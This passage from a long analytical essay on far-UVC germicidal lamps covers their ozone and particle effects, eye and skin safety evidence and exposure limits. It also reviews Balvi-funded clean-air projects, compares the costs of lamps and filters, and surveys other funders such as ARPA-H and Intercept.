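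| 0.8 | 5.4 | 15.2 | 20.6 |
| 3 | 2.3 | 23.8 | 26.1 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 27.6 | 28.5 |

On these assumptions, a room with the lamp and 0.8 air changes has less ozone than a room with 3 air changes and no lamp. So it seems inconsistent to reject the lamp because of its ozone while recommending open windows. Ventilation does have other benefits, including removing the vapours that ozone reacts with.

A second Balvi-funded study, *Ozone and ultra-fine particle concentrations in a hotel quarantine facility* (Kalliomäki, Sobhani and colleagues, 2023), measured the air in a Baltimore hotel. In a sealed guest room with almost no ventilation, ozone averaged 3 ppb with the lamps off and 16 ppb with them on. In an ordinary room with 1.4 air changes an hour, the averages were 12 and 14 ppb. Outdoor ozone varied during the measurements, so Kalliomäki and colleagues adjusted for it and estimated that the lamps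 added 5.7 ppb. Total ozone was still 6 to 12 ppb lower than outdoors.

### The Columbia conference room

Researchers at Columbia University got a more reassuring result with a dimmer lamp. In *Effects of germicidal far-UVC on ozone and particulate matter*, a study sponsored by the US National Science Foundation, Hosseini Narouei, Tang and colleagues (2025) compared ozone in a furnished conference room with ozone in the lounge outside, which had no lamps. The conference room was about 42 cubic metres and had 1.3 air changes an hour. They report no significant change in ozone with one lamp, the number its manufacturer recommends for a room that size, and an increase of 5 to 10 ppb with four.

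Their averages are less clear-cut. Before they switched on the single lamp, the conference room had 3.36 ppb less ozone than the lounge. Afterwards it had only 0.62 ppb less, a relative rise of 2.7 ppb, which is much larger than their margins of error. With four lamps, the conference room went from 2.56 ppb less ozone than the lounge to 6.98 ppb more, a relative rise of 9.5 ppb.

The single lamp probably did not cause all of the 2.7 ppb increase in ozone. The four lamps were a brighter model and together emitted about 14 times as much light as the single lamp. If ozone production is proportional to light output, the single lamp should have added about 0.7 ppb. Background ozone in the suite varied between 2 and 20 ppb during the day, and a slight change in how ozone in the two rooms followed the background level could explain the rest. The experiment is good evidence that one dim lamp adds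 little ozone, but it was not sensitive enough to show that such a lamp adds none.

Columbia University Irving Medical Center earlier reported no measurable change in ozone or particles in the mouse-cage room, but this is weaker reassurance because the room had 36 air changes an hour. At that rate, even a lamp that makes 22 ppb of ozone an hour would add only about 0.6 ppb. Few offices or classrooms have nearly that much ventilation.

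How much ozone builds up depends on the intensity of the light as well as the ventilation. *Indoor Air Quality Implications of Germicidal 222 nm Light* (Barber, Goss and colleagues, 2023) recommends combining low intensities with ventilation, as do Hosseini Narouei and colleagues. In the Colorado chamber, most filtered lamps produced about 10 ppb of ozone an hour for each µW/cm² of average light. The Leeds test that gave 35 equivalent air changes per hour used an average of 0.14 µW/cm², which would produce about 1.4 ppb an hour. That would add less than 1 ppb to the air, even in the taped-up Colorado office.

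### From ozone to fine particles

Ozone also reacts with vapours from cleaning products, furniture and people. Limonene, which gives many cleaners their citrus smell, reacts especially fast. Some of the resulting compounds evaporate less easily than limonene, so they condense into particles small enough to travel deep into the lungs. Peng and colleagues consider these fine particles a more serious problem than the ozone itself, because they can cause many times more deaths.

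Jenks and colleagues, whose work Balvi also supported, studied the reaction in the same Teflon chamber. They used a lamp to make about 20 ppb of ozone, added about 20 ppb of limonene, and later switched the lamp on and off every half hour. Particles formed faster when the lamp was on. Ordinary ozone chemistry explained nearly all of this. The light did not seem to set off any unexpected reactions, so researchers can use existing models to estimate the risk.

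David Brenner of Columbia, who helped develop far-UVC, doubts that the particles matter much in practice. He argues that ozone at such low concentrations reacts so slowly that even weak ventilation carries the vapours out of the room first. He makes an exception for limonene and suggests turning the lamps off while people clean with it.

A rough calculation from the published reaction rate suggests that, at 0.8 air changes an hour, 5.4 ppb of lamp ozone would consume about 10% of the limonene each hour, so roughly a ninth of it would react before ventilation removed it. If the room holds a steady 10 ppb of limonene and a fifth of the reacted mass ends up in particles, the lamp adds about 1.3 micrograms of particles per cubic metre. At 3 air changes an hour, it adds about 0.15. Both figures could be up to about twice as high, because the reaction also creates hydroxyl radicals, which attack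 more limonene. The World Health Organization's guideline for fine particles is a yearly average of 5 micrograms per cubic metre, so the lamp's contribution is noticeable at 0.8 air changes an hour and trivial at 3. Brenner is probably right about most other vapours, which react more slowly.

Particle measurements in real rooms are mixed. Kalliomäki and colleagues found no clear link between the lamps and ultrafine particles. In the Columbia conference room, the particle count did not change with one lamp, though the researchers measured for only 35 minutes after switching it on. The count rose by 16% with four lamps, but this is from a single dataset and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.11).

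The Colorado group has since tested its model in an unoccupied office (Rutherford, Peng and colleagues, 2026, *Measurements and Modeling of GUV222-Driven Increases in SOA Concentrations*). When limonene was released continuously, the model predicted the particles accurately, and Rutherford and colleagues conclude that the lamps increase people's exposure. Brief releases of limonene produced many ultrafine particles but little extra mass. Most other vapours also became more concentrated under the lamps, possibly because ozone was reacting with the room's surfaces. Brenner's argument, which concerns reactions in the air, would not rule that out.

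Upper-room UV has the same problem to some extent. *Model Evaluation of Secondary Chemistry due to Disinfection of Indoor Air* (Peng, Miller and Jimenez, 2023), another paper that acknowledges Balvi, simulated a classroom-sized room with either kind of light, set to remove virus equally fast. The 254 nm upper-room light makes no ozone, but it breaks up ozone from outdoors, creating hydroxyl radicals that also lead to particles. Far-UVC had a smaller effect than upper-room UV at 3 and 9 air changes an hour, but a larger one at 0.3, a typical rate for a home.

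In the same simulation, adding germicidal light cut the risk of infection about 22-fold at 0.3 air changes an hour but only fourfold at 9. So far-UVC protects people most in the rooms where it pollutes most. *The Impact of UVC Light on Indoor Air Chemistry* (Carter and colleagues, 2025) calls for quantitatively comparing the long-term health benefits with the harm from the pollution. That seems the right comparison, but it requires an estimate of how many infections the lamps prevent, and the trials so far have not provided a reliable one.

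California bars the sale of portable air cleaners that emit more than 50 ppb of ozone. In April 2026, researchers at the University of California, Davis, completed a study for the state's Air Resources Board, *Characterizing Ozone Emissions from Ultraviolet Germicidal Irradiation Air Disinfection Devices* (Pistochini, Bennett and Khoshnevis Ansari, 2026). They reviewed the literature, interviewed experts and modelled a classroom with a ceiling-mounted far-UVC system, comparing its effect on ozone with that of increased ventilation. They also listed gaps in the evidence for future research. I have found no new rule based on the study so far.

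### Skin and eyes

Tissue absorbs about half of 207 nm far-UVC light within the first 0.3 micrometres, and 222 nm light goes somewhat deeper. The eye lacks the dead outer layer that shields skin, but the cornea's surface layer is five to seven cells thick. In rats, 222 nm light reached only the topmost of these cells, which the eye soon sheds.

The evidence on skin is fairly reassuring. Kousha, O'Mahoney and colleagues (2023), in *222 nm Far‐UVC from filtered Krypton‐Chloride excimer lamps*, cite studies that found no immediate effect on skin at doses up to 1,500 mJ/cm² from filtered lamps. The filter is important here too because it blocks longer wavelengths, which penetrate deeper. They also cite evidence that the most common skin cancers are unlikely at current exposure limits, but say that other long-term effects need study. Peng, Miller and Jimenez call the claim of safety controversial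 and cite a 2022 study in which 222 nm light damaged the DNA of mammalian cells. Cells in a laboratory usually lack the layer of dead skin that would protect them in a person.

Safety is harder to establish for the eyes. In a 1973 experiment on three people, light of about 220 nm inflamed the cornea at a dose of only 10 mJ/cm². Later researchers doubt this figure because the equipment let through a wide band of wavelengths, including more harmful ones. Rats' eyes tolerated up to 5,000 mJ/cm² from a modern lamp.

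In *Interventional human ocular safety experiments for 222‐nm far‐ultraviolet‐C lamp irradiation*, Sugihara, Kaidzu and colleagues (2024) tested modern lamps on five volunteers, who watched films for two to six hours with a lamp shining at their faces from two metres away. They wore glasses that blocked ultraviolet from the left eye only. The right eye received 22 mJ/cm² in one volunteer, 50 in two and 75 in the other two. Doctors examined the volunteers a day later and after one, three and six months, and found no significant inflammation or lasting damage.

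But all five volunteers reported watering, dryness or mild pain, and only in the unprotected eye. The symptoms started two to three hours into the exposure and ended within 11 hours of its start. Sugihara and colleagues acknowledge that the first examination could have missed short-lived damage to the eye's surface, because it came after the symptoms had gone. Ushio, which makes the lamps, funded the study and employs one of its authors.

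Kousha and colleagues tested far-UVC lamps in conditions closer to ordinary use. They put eight lamps in the ceiling of a classroom in St Andrews, where 37 people spent at least five hours on each of three separate days. The lamps were off on one day, on for a tenth of the time on another, and on continuously on the third. Questionnaires showed no increase in eye discomfort on any of the days or in the following week.

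The volunteers' eyes probably received very little light. Sensors on their caps recorded at most 50 mJ/cm², and measurements on a mannequin suggest that the eyes get on average about 6% of the dose on top of the head, or about 3 mJ/cm² for the highest reading. The share varies widely with where a person sits and looks, but the two studies are compatible. Working under a lamp does not seem to be uncomfortable, even though staring at one for hours is.

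### How much light is too much?

Expert bodies disagree about the exposure limit for 222 nm light. As of August 2025, the American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists (ACGIH) advised no more than 160 mJ/cm² to the eyes and 480 mJ/cm² to the skin over eight hours, equivalent to average irradiances of about 5.5 and 16.6 µW/cm². The International Commission on Non-Ionizing Radiation Protection (ICNIRP) advised no more than 23 mJ/cm² over eight hours, or about 0.8 µW/cm². ACGIH's eye limit was once 22 mJ/cm², close to ICNIRP's, but ACGIH raised it about sevenfold.

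The animal experiments support a higher limit, and ceiling lamps rarely shine straight into anyone's eyes. But the American limit of 160 mJ/cm² is more than twice the highest dose in the Japanese study, where both volunteers who received 75 mJ/cm² reported mild pain. The volunteer who received 22 mJ/cm², just below the international limit, had only a sensation of watering. The American limit may well prevent lasting injury, but someone who looks towards a lamp all day might still feel discomfort.

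Neither limit accounts for ozone. According to Peng and colleagues, a room that meets the American limit for the eyes typically has an average light level of 0.3 to 1.5 µW/cm². At 10 ppb of ozone an hour for each µW/cm², a poorly ventilated room like their office would gain about 2 to 9 ppb. They want ACGIH and similar bodies to set additional limits for air quality, and suggest carbon dioxide alarms to warn of poor ventilation. Following the stricter international limit would also reduce the ozone.

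The largest gap is in long-term data. Sugihara and colleagues cite a hospital clinic where a year of observation under 222 nm lamps found no acute or chronic harm. Kousha and colleagues mention six eye doctors who worked under such lamps for more than a year without ill effects. A year is too short to rule out cancer or cataracts, which can take decades to appear, and six people are too few to reveal an uncommon problem.

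The volunteers were also healthier than many of the people who would live or work under the lamps. Kousha and colleagues excluded anyone with an eye condition, unusual sensitivity to light, a weakened immune system or a history of skin cancer. Sugihara and colleagues excluded people with dry eyes or eczema. Neither study included children. Many people in care homes, hospitals and schools, which are among the most useful places to clean the air, belong to groups that these studies left out.

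## What would it take to put air disinfection into ordinary buildings?

To disinfect the air in an ordinary building, someone has to buy the equipment, install it properly and leave it switched on. Very few owners do all three. Balvi has funded some work on each of these problems. The project it backed that seems to have reached the most rooms is a $60 box of filters that schoolchildren can build, which doesn't use ultraviolet light.

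Recipients have confirmed four Balvi gifts for clean air and stated the amounts: $15 million to the University of California San Diego, $9.4 million to Maryland, and $300,000 each to the University of Connecticut and Arizona State University. Only the last two gifts, which total $600,000 of the $25 million, went to projects mainly about putting devices in rooms.

### Home-made filters in schools

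The Connecticut grant dates from August 2022, according to the UConn Indoor Air Quality Initiative (2022). It supported volunteers who build Corsi-Rosenthal boxes, in which a box fan pulls air through filters taped together into a cube. A box takes about half an hour to build. Marina Creed, a nurse practitioner, started the project to protect her multiple sclerosis patients, many of whom have weak immune systems. The volunteers had already placed more than 400 boxes in schools, libraries and shelters when the money arrived, and the UConn Foundation expected the grant to fund more.

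UConn Today's *UConn Keeping Air in Connecticut Classrooms Safe* (2024) reports that the total was over 700 boxes by October 2024. Materials for 300 more boxes would cost about $18,000, so most of the grant probably went to its other purposes, including air monitors, testing and lessons for schools.

Arizona State University received its gift in the same month and had similar plans, according to ASU News' *ASU receives 1st cryptocurrency gift to support clean air work* (2022). The researchers planned to put particle monitors in classrooms and lend 50 carbon dioxide monitors through ten public libraries so that people could find badly ventilated rooms. They had already built 275 filter boxes. ASU's *Clean Indoor Air Project* now reports more than 400, in over 200 schools.

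The boxes work well in laboratory tests. Scientists at the US Environmental Protection Agency released the test virus MS2 into a large chamber with one box running. According to UConn Today, 97% was gone after 30 minutes and 99.4% after an hour. This equals about 7 and 5 air changes per hour, including any virus that settled or died by itself. *Efficacy of Do-It-Yourself air filtration units in reducing exposure* reports that, in a mock classroom with breathing machines, each extra air change per hour cut exposure by about 10%. Two boxes added up to 12.4 air changes per hour, enough to cut exposure by 73%.

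The effect in real classrooms was smaller. The Connecticut and Arizona teams monitored 53 classrooms in five schools for six months. ASU News' *New research* (2024) reports that in Arizona a box reduced fine particles by 43.3% and the broader category that includes coarse dust by 30.6%. By the same formula that converts the Leeds lamp results into air changes, a 43.3% drop means the room lost fine particles about three-quarters faster with the box. That is a worthwhile improvement, but the reduction is far below 99% because new particles keep arriving in an occupied room. The study measured particles of every kind, so it cannot show how many infections the boxes prevented.

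On 22 October 2024, Connecticut's State Bond Commission approved $11.5 million for the university to bring the boxes to every public school classroom in the state. UConn Today attributes the funding to several years of community service and research and doesn't mention Balvi. It gives more space to Eniola Shokunbi, a schoolgirl who had written to ask for help building a purifier and wanted to test it by tracking how often her classmates were off sick.

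At $60 a box, $11.5 million would buy materials for about 190,000 boxes, or one for every two or three public school pupils in Connecticut. Materials must therefore be a small part of the budget. Somebody also has to deliver the boxes, build them and keep replacing the filters.

### Research in San Diego and training in Maryland

Balvi's largest known gift for clean air, $15 million to UC San Diego, is the least connected to installing equipment. The university announced in March 2023 that the money would establish a Meta-Institute for Airborne Disease in a Changing Climate, or "Airborne Institute". Its co-directors are Kimberly Prather, an atmospheric chemist, and Rommie Amaro, a computational chemist, according to CAICE, the aerosol research centre that Prather founded. The institute is meant to find out how, when and where airborne pathogens spread, according to the University of Minnesota's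 *ME Professor Chris Hogan Part of $15M Donation for Research*. Attridge (2023), in *Ethereum Founder Donates $15M in Cryptocurrency to UC San Diego*, adds that all the research will be public, as Buterin usually requires.

Knowing more about how viruses survive in exhaled droplets would help predict how well a lamp works outside the laboratory. No results credited to the institute have turned up so far, although its researchers may have published some without naming it.

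Part of Balvi's gift to the University of Maryland paid for research on public attitudes to germicidal light, because Donald Milton thought these would determine whether it could come into wide use. He had watched masks and vaccines become political during COVID. The university planned to involve health communication specialists and researchers who already worked with Black barbershops and hair salons.

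Another part was for working with ultraviolet safety experts and a trade association of lighting contractors to train and certify installers. Badly aimed upper-room lamps can hurt people's eyes, and badly placed far-UVC lamps can leave much of a room untreated. Occupants are unlikely to notice the untreated areas because they can't see ultraviolet.

### Why owners hesitate

Price is becoming less of an obstacle, at least in rich countries. One well-known far-UVC lamp, the Krypton-11, costs about $2,500, but the Aerolamp, which uses the same make of bulb, costs $500. The bulb should last 10,000 to 14,000 hours, or about five years in a room that people use 42 hours a week. In a care home where the lamp is always on, the bulb would last only 14 to 19 months. Many cheaper bulbs probably last 1,000 to 2,000 hours.

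Including electricity, an Aerolamp in an office costs about $103 a year. If a day's sick leave costs the employer $200, the lamp pays for itself by preventing about half a day of sick leave a year among everyone in the room. No trial has reliably shown that a lamp does this, and an employer can't see which infections it prevented. A landlord who buys the lamp may not gain anything, since the savings go to the tenant.

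Elsewhere, lamps are still too expensive for most people. In Nigeria, an Aerolamp costs about nine times the monthly minimum wage. Ultraviolet light also doesn't remove dust or smoke, so a filter is usually a better purchase in places with dirty air.

Cautious buyers also have few official standards to rely on. *Hospital surface disinfection using ultraviolet germicidal irradiation technology*, a 2022 review, found no agreed European or international standard for measuring how well ultraviolet decontaminates a room. The review mostly covers surfaces, but air has a similar problem because a lamp's rating depends on the room and the microbe. *Exploring Far-UVC* (2025) notes that the US Food and Drug Administration does not oversee far-UVC. The $500 Aerolamp apparently lacked safety certification in spring 2026, though the company was working on a cheaper, certified version.

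Official American advice favours older technologies. CDC's *Improving Air Cleanliness* (2024) recommends better filters and describes germicidal light as a supplement, either in the upper room or inside ventilation ducts. It does not mention far-UVC, and it urges caution with emerging technologies. A school that buys far-UVC lamps therefore cannot cite this guidance if anybody objects, as it could if it bought filters.

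Governments have made few commitments that might change this. Brown University's Clean Indoor Air Initiative launched a Global Pledge for Healthy Indoor Air in September 2025. By July 2026, only France, Montenegro, and the cities of Boston and Melbourne had signed it.

Open designs might bring prices down further. The OpenLuminaire, a 222 nm lamp whose plans anyone may copy, gained open-hardware certification in June 2025, according to OSHWA's *Open Luminaire* (2025). Buterin's open-source condition was meant to encourage projects like this, but there is no evidence that Balvi funded this one. The closely related Aerolamp team describes itself in Manifund's *Make and sell UVC disinfectant lamps* as self-funded, with some seed capital and profits from selling 3D-printed kits.

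### Filters or lamps?

In a 2026 essay, Damon Binder argued that filters should come before far-UVC. He reasoned that both lower the amount of live virus in the air and that an equivalent air change is worth the same from either device, so buyers should choose the cheaper one. He thought that was the filter at current prices.

Jeff Kaufman (2026), in *Contra Binder on far-UVC and filtration*, replied that Binder had priced the $2,500 lamp and overlooked the $500 one. Kaufman, who has no stake in Aerolamp, redid the sums for 11,000 hours of use over five years. The small room in his comparison has a floor of 30 square metres and the large one 240, both with 2.5-metre ceilings. The hall has the same floor as the large room but a 6-metre ceiling. The table gives his cost of each equivalent air change per hour:

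| Device | Small room, filters at full speed | Small room, filters at half speed | Large room, half speed | Hall, half speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AirFanta 3Pro purifier | $53 | $106 | $848 | $2,035 |
| Aerolamp | $53 | $53 | $230 | $316 |
| Box fan with a filter | $79 | $158 | $1,264 | $3,033 |
| Corsi-Rosenthal box | $95 | $190 | $1,520 | $3,648 |

The lamp is silent but the AirFanta is noisy, so Kaufman includes half speed. At full speed, he writes, the purifier makes conversation difficult in the same room, so people unplug it. American schools have had this problem on a large scale. David Carel of the non-profit Clean Air for Schools told Zimmer and Gutman that many schools threw out the purifiers they had bought during the pandemic.

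Binder accepted the point about the cheaper lamp and added it to his essay. He also agreed that lamps do better in large rooms, where the light travels further and treats more air before it hits a wall. But he thought Kaufman had exaggerated how much less air a filter cleans when it runs quietly. Kaufman cited a review in which turning an AirFanta down from 56 to 45 decibels cut its output by 40%. That would make its price in the small room $88, still more than the lamp's.

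In large rooms, the lamp is still cheaper than the AirFanta after two adjustments. Kaufman's figures of $230 and $316 for the lamp seem to leave out its gradual dimming, and including it raises them to about $270 and $370. Running the AirFanta at full speed would halve its cost to $424 and $1,018.

For small rooms the comparison is much less certain, because the lamp's cost of $53 per equivalent air change depends on the microbe. The computer model Kaufman used gave a median of 11.6 equivalent air changes per hour across 25 bacteria and viruses, with a range from 0.4 to 44. Allowing for dimming, one equivalent air change costs from about $14 for the most sensitive microbe to nearly $1,400 for the most resistant. A filter's cost doesn't vary this way, which is an advantage against an unknown disease. Kaufman also kept the lamp within the American exposure limits. Under the stricter international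 limit, a buyer might have to dim the lamp or aim it elsewhere, and would get less clean air for the money.

Filters therefore look like the better first purchase for most homes and small offices, since they also remove smoke and pollen and make no ozone. Even Vivian Belenky of Aerolamp advises people to get an air purifier first and add a lamp later. Lamps make more sense in halls, canteens and other large rooms where many people gather. The home-made box is the most expensive option in Kaufman's table. An ASU News headline said such boxes beat commercial purifiers "for fraction of cost", which may have been true of the models the researchers had in mind but isn't true of the AirFanta.

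These prices are for cleaner air, which may not reduce illness. HealthDay's *HEPA purifiers do not reduce viral exposures in classrooms* (2025) reports a trial in which Ye Sun of Boston Children's Hospital and colleagues put either four purifiers or four identical-looking dummies into each of 200 elementary school classrooms. The working purifiers were not associated with any reduction in high exposure to viruses. So filters, though cheap per air change, have the same gap in their evidence as lamps.

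*Germicidal Ultraviolet Light (GUV) and Disease Transmission Reduction*, a late 2023 study by Bettle and Ruhl for the charity adviser Founders Pledge, argued instead that donors should support germicidal light in general, with the wavelength chosen to suit each setting. Upper-room UV already works fairly well, and Bettle and Ruhl did not think the evidence for far-UVC was strong enough to justify promoting it above other kinds. They worried that a rushed launch might lock in an inferior technology or turn the public against all germicidal light for a very long time. The Maryland gift fits this advice well because it is not limited to far-UVC.

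Some enthusiasts are less patient. The *Aerodrop far-UVC lamp giveaway* offered 100 lamps in January 2026 on the grounds that far-UVC "deserves to be everywhere". A hundred lamps are unlikely to cause a backlash, and their owners may learn something useful about living with them. Bettle and Ruhl's warning would matter more if a government put lamps in thousands of schools before anyone had studied how the light affects children's eyes.

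### Who else is paying

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, entered the field at about the same time as Balvi. In 2022 it recommended $3.2 million over three years for David Brenner's group at Columbia. Open Philanthropy's *Request for information*, which closed in August 2023, also asked for ideas on far-UVC's safety, effectiveness and environmental effects, and on how to get people to adopt it.

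The US government's Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H) is spending far more, $150 million, on a programme called BREATHE. Four teams are building systems that detect germs in the air and respond automatically. Zimmer and Gutman describe prototypes that the teams showed in Washington in June 2026. One could detect ten hazards, including influenza and the coronavirus. When it detects a virus, a system in a hospital might switch on ultraviolet lamps in the ventilation, and one in a school would switch on filters. Running the equipment only when necessary would reduce noise and make bulbs last longer.

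The school team, led by the company Poppy, has won up to $39 million, according to *How to Improve Indoor Air Quality in K-12 Classrooms* (Casey, 2026). Another team plans to test its system at the Walter Reed military hospital in 2028.

ARPA-H wants each system to cut respiratory illness by at least 25% and to earn a 10% return on investment. The first target is ambitious, since a 25% reduction was slightly beyond the favourable end of the confidence interval in the Australian care-home trial. But building owners ask about returns, and a system that met both targets would give them a financial reason to install it. Giorgio Buonanno of the University of Cassino (a different Buonanno from the one who led the mouse-room study) doubts that the approach is realistic and would prefer to require a certain amount of ventilation and check it with carbon dioxide sensors.

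The largest new funder is Intercept, a $500 million philanthropic initiative that Ransohoff, Petty and Sok (2026) announced in June 2026 in *Ending respiratory infections*. It will fund filters and far-UVC, as well as drugs, vaccines or sprays that would protect people against many respiratory viruses at once. Ransohoff and colleagues argue that neither cleaning the air nor protecting people with these products is likely to reach enough people by itself. They expect at most about 60% of people to take such a drug, vaccine or spray. For building equipment, they note that only about 40% of American commercial buildings have fire sprinklers.

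To check their argument, suppose a virus infects three people per case. If 60% of people take a product that is 90% effective, each case infects about 1.4 others, so the virus still spreads. If air cleaning cuts infection tenfold in the rooms that have it, stopping the virus requires cleaning the air in rooms that would otherwise account for about 31% of all infections, compared with 74% without the product. Reaching 31% might be possible without cleaning the air in homes, but reaching 74% probably would not. If the product were only 75% effective, which is Intercept's minimum goal, the required share would rise from 31% to about 44%.
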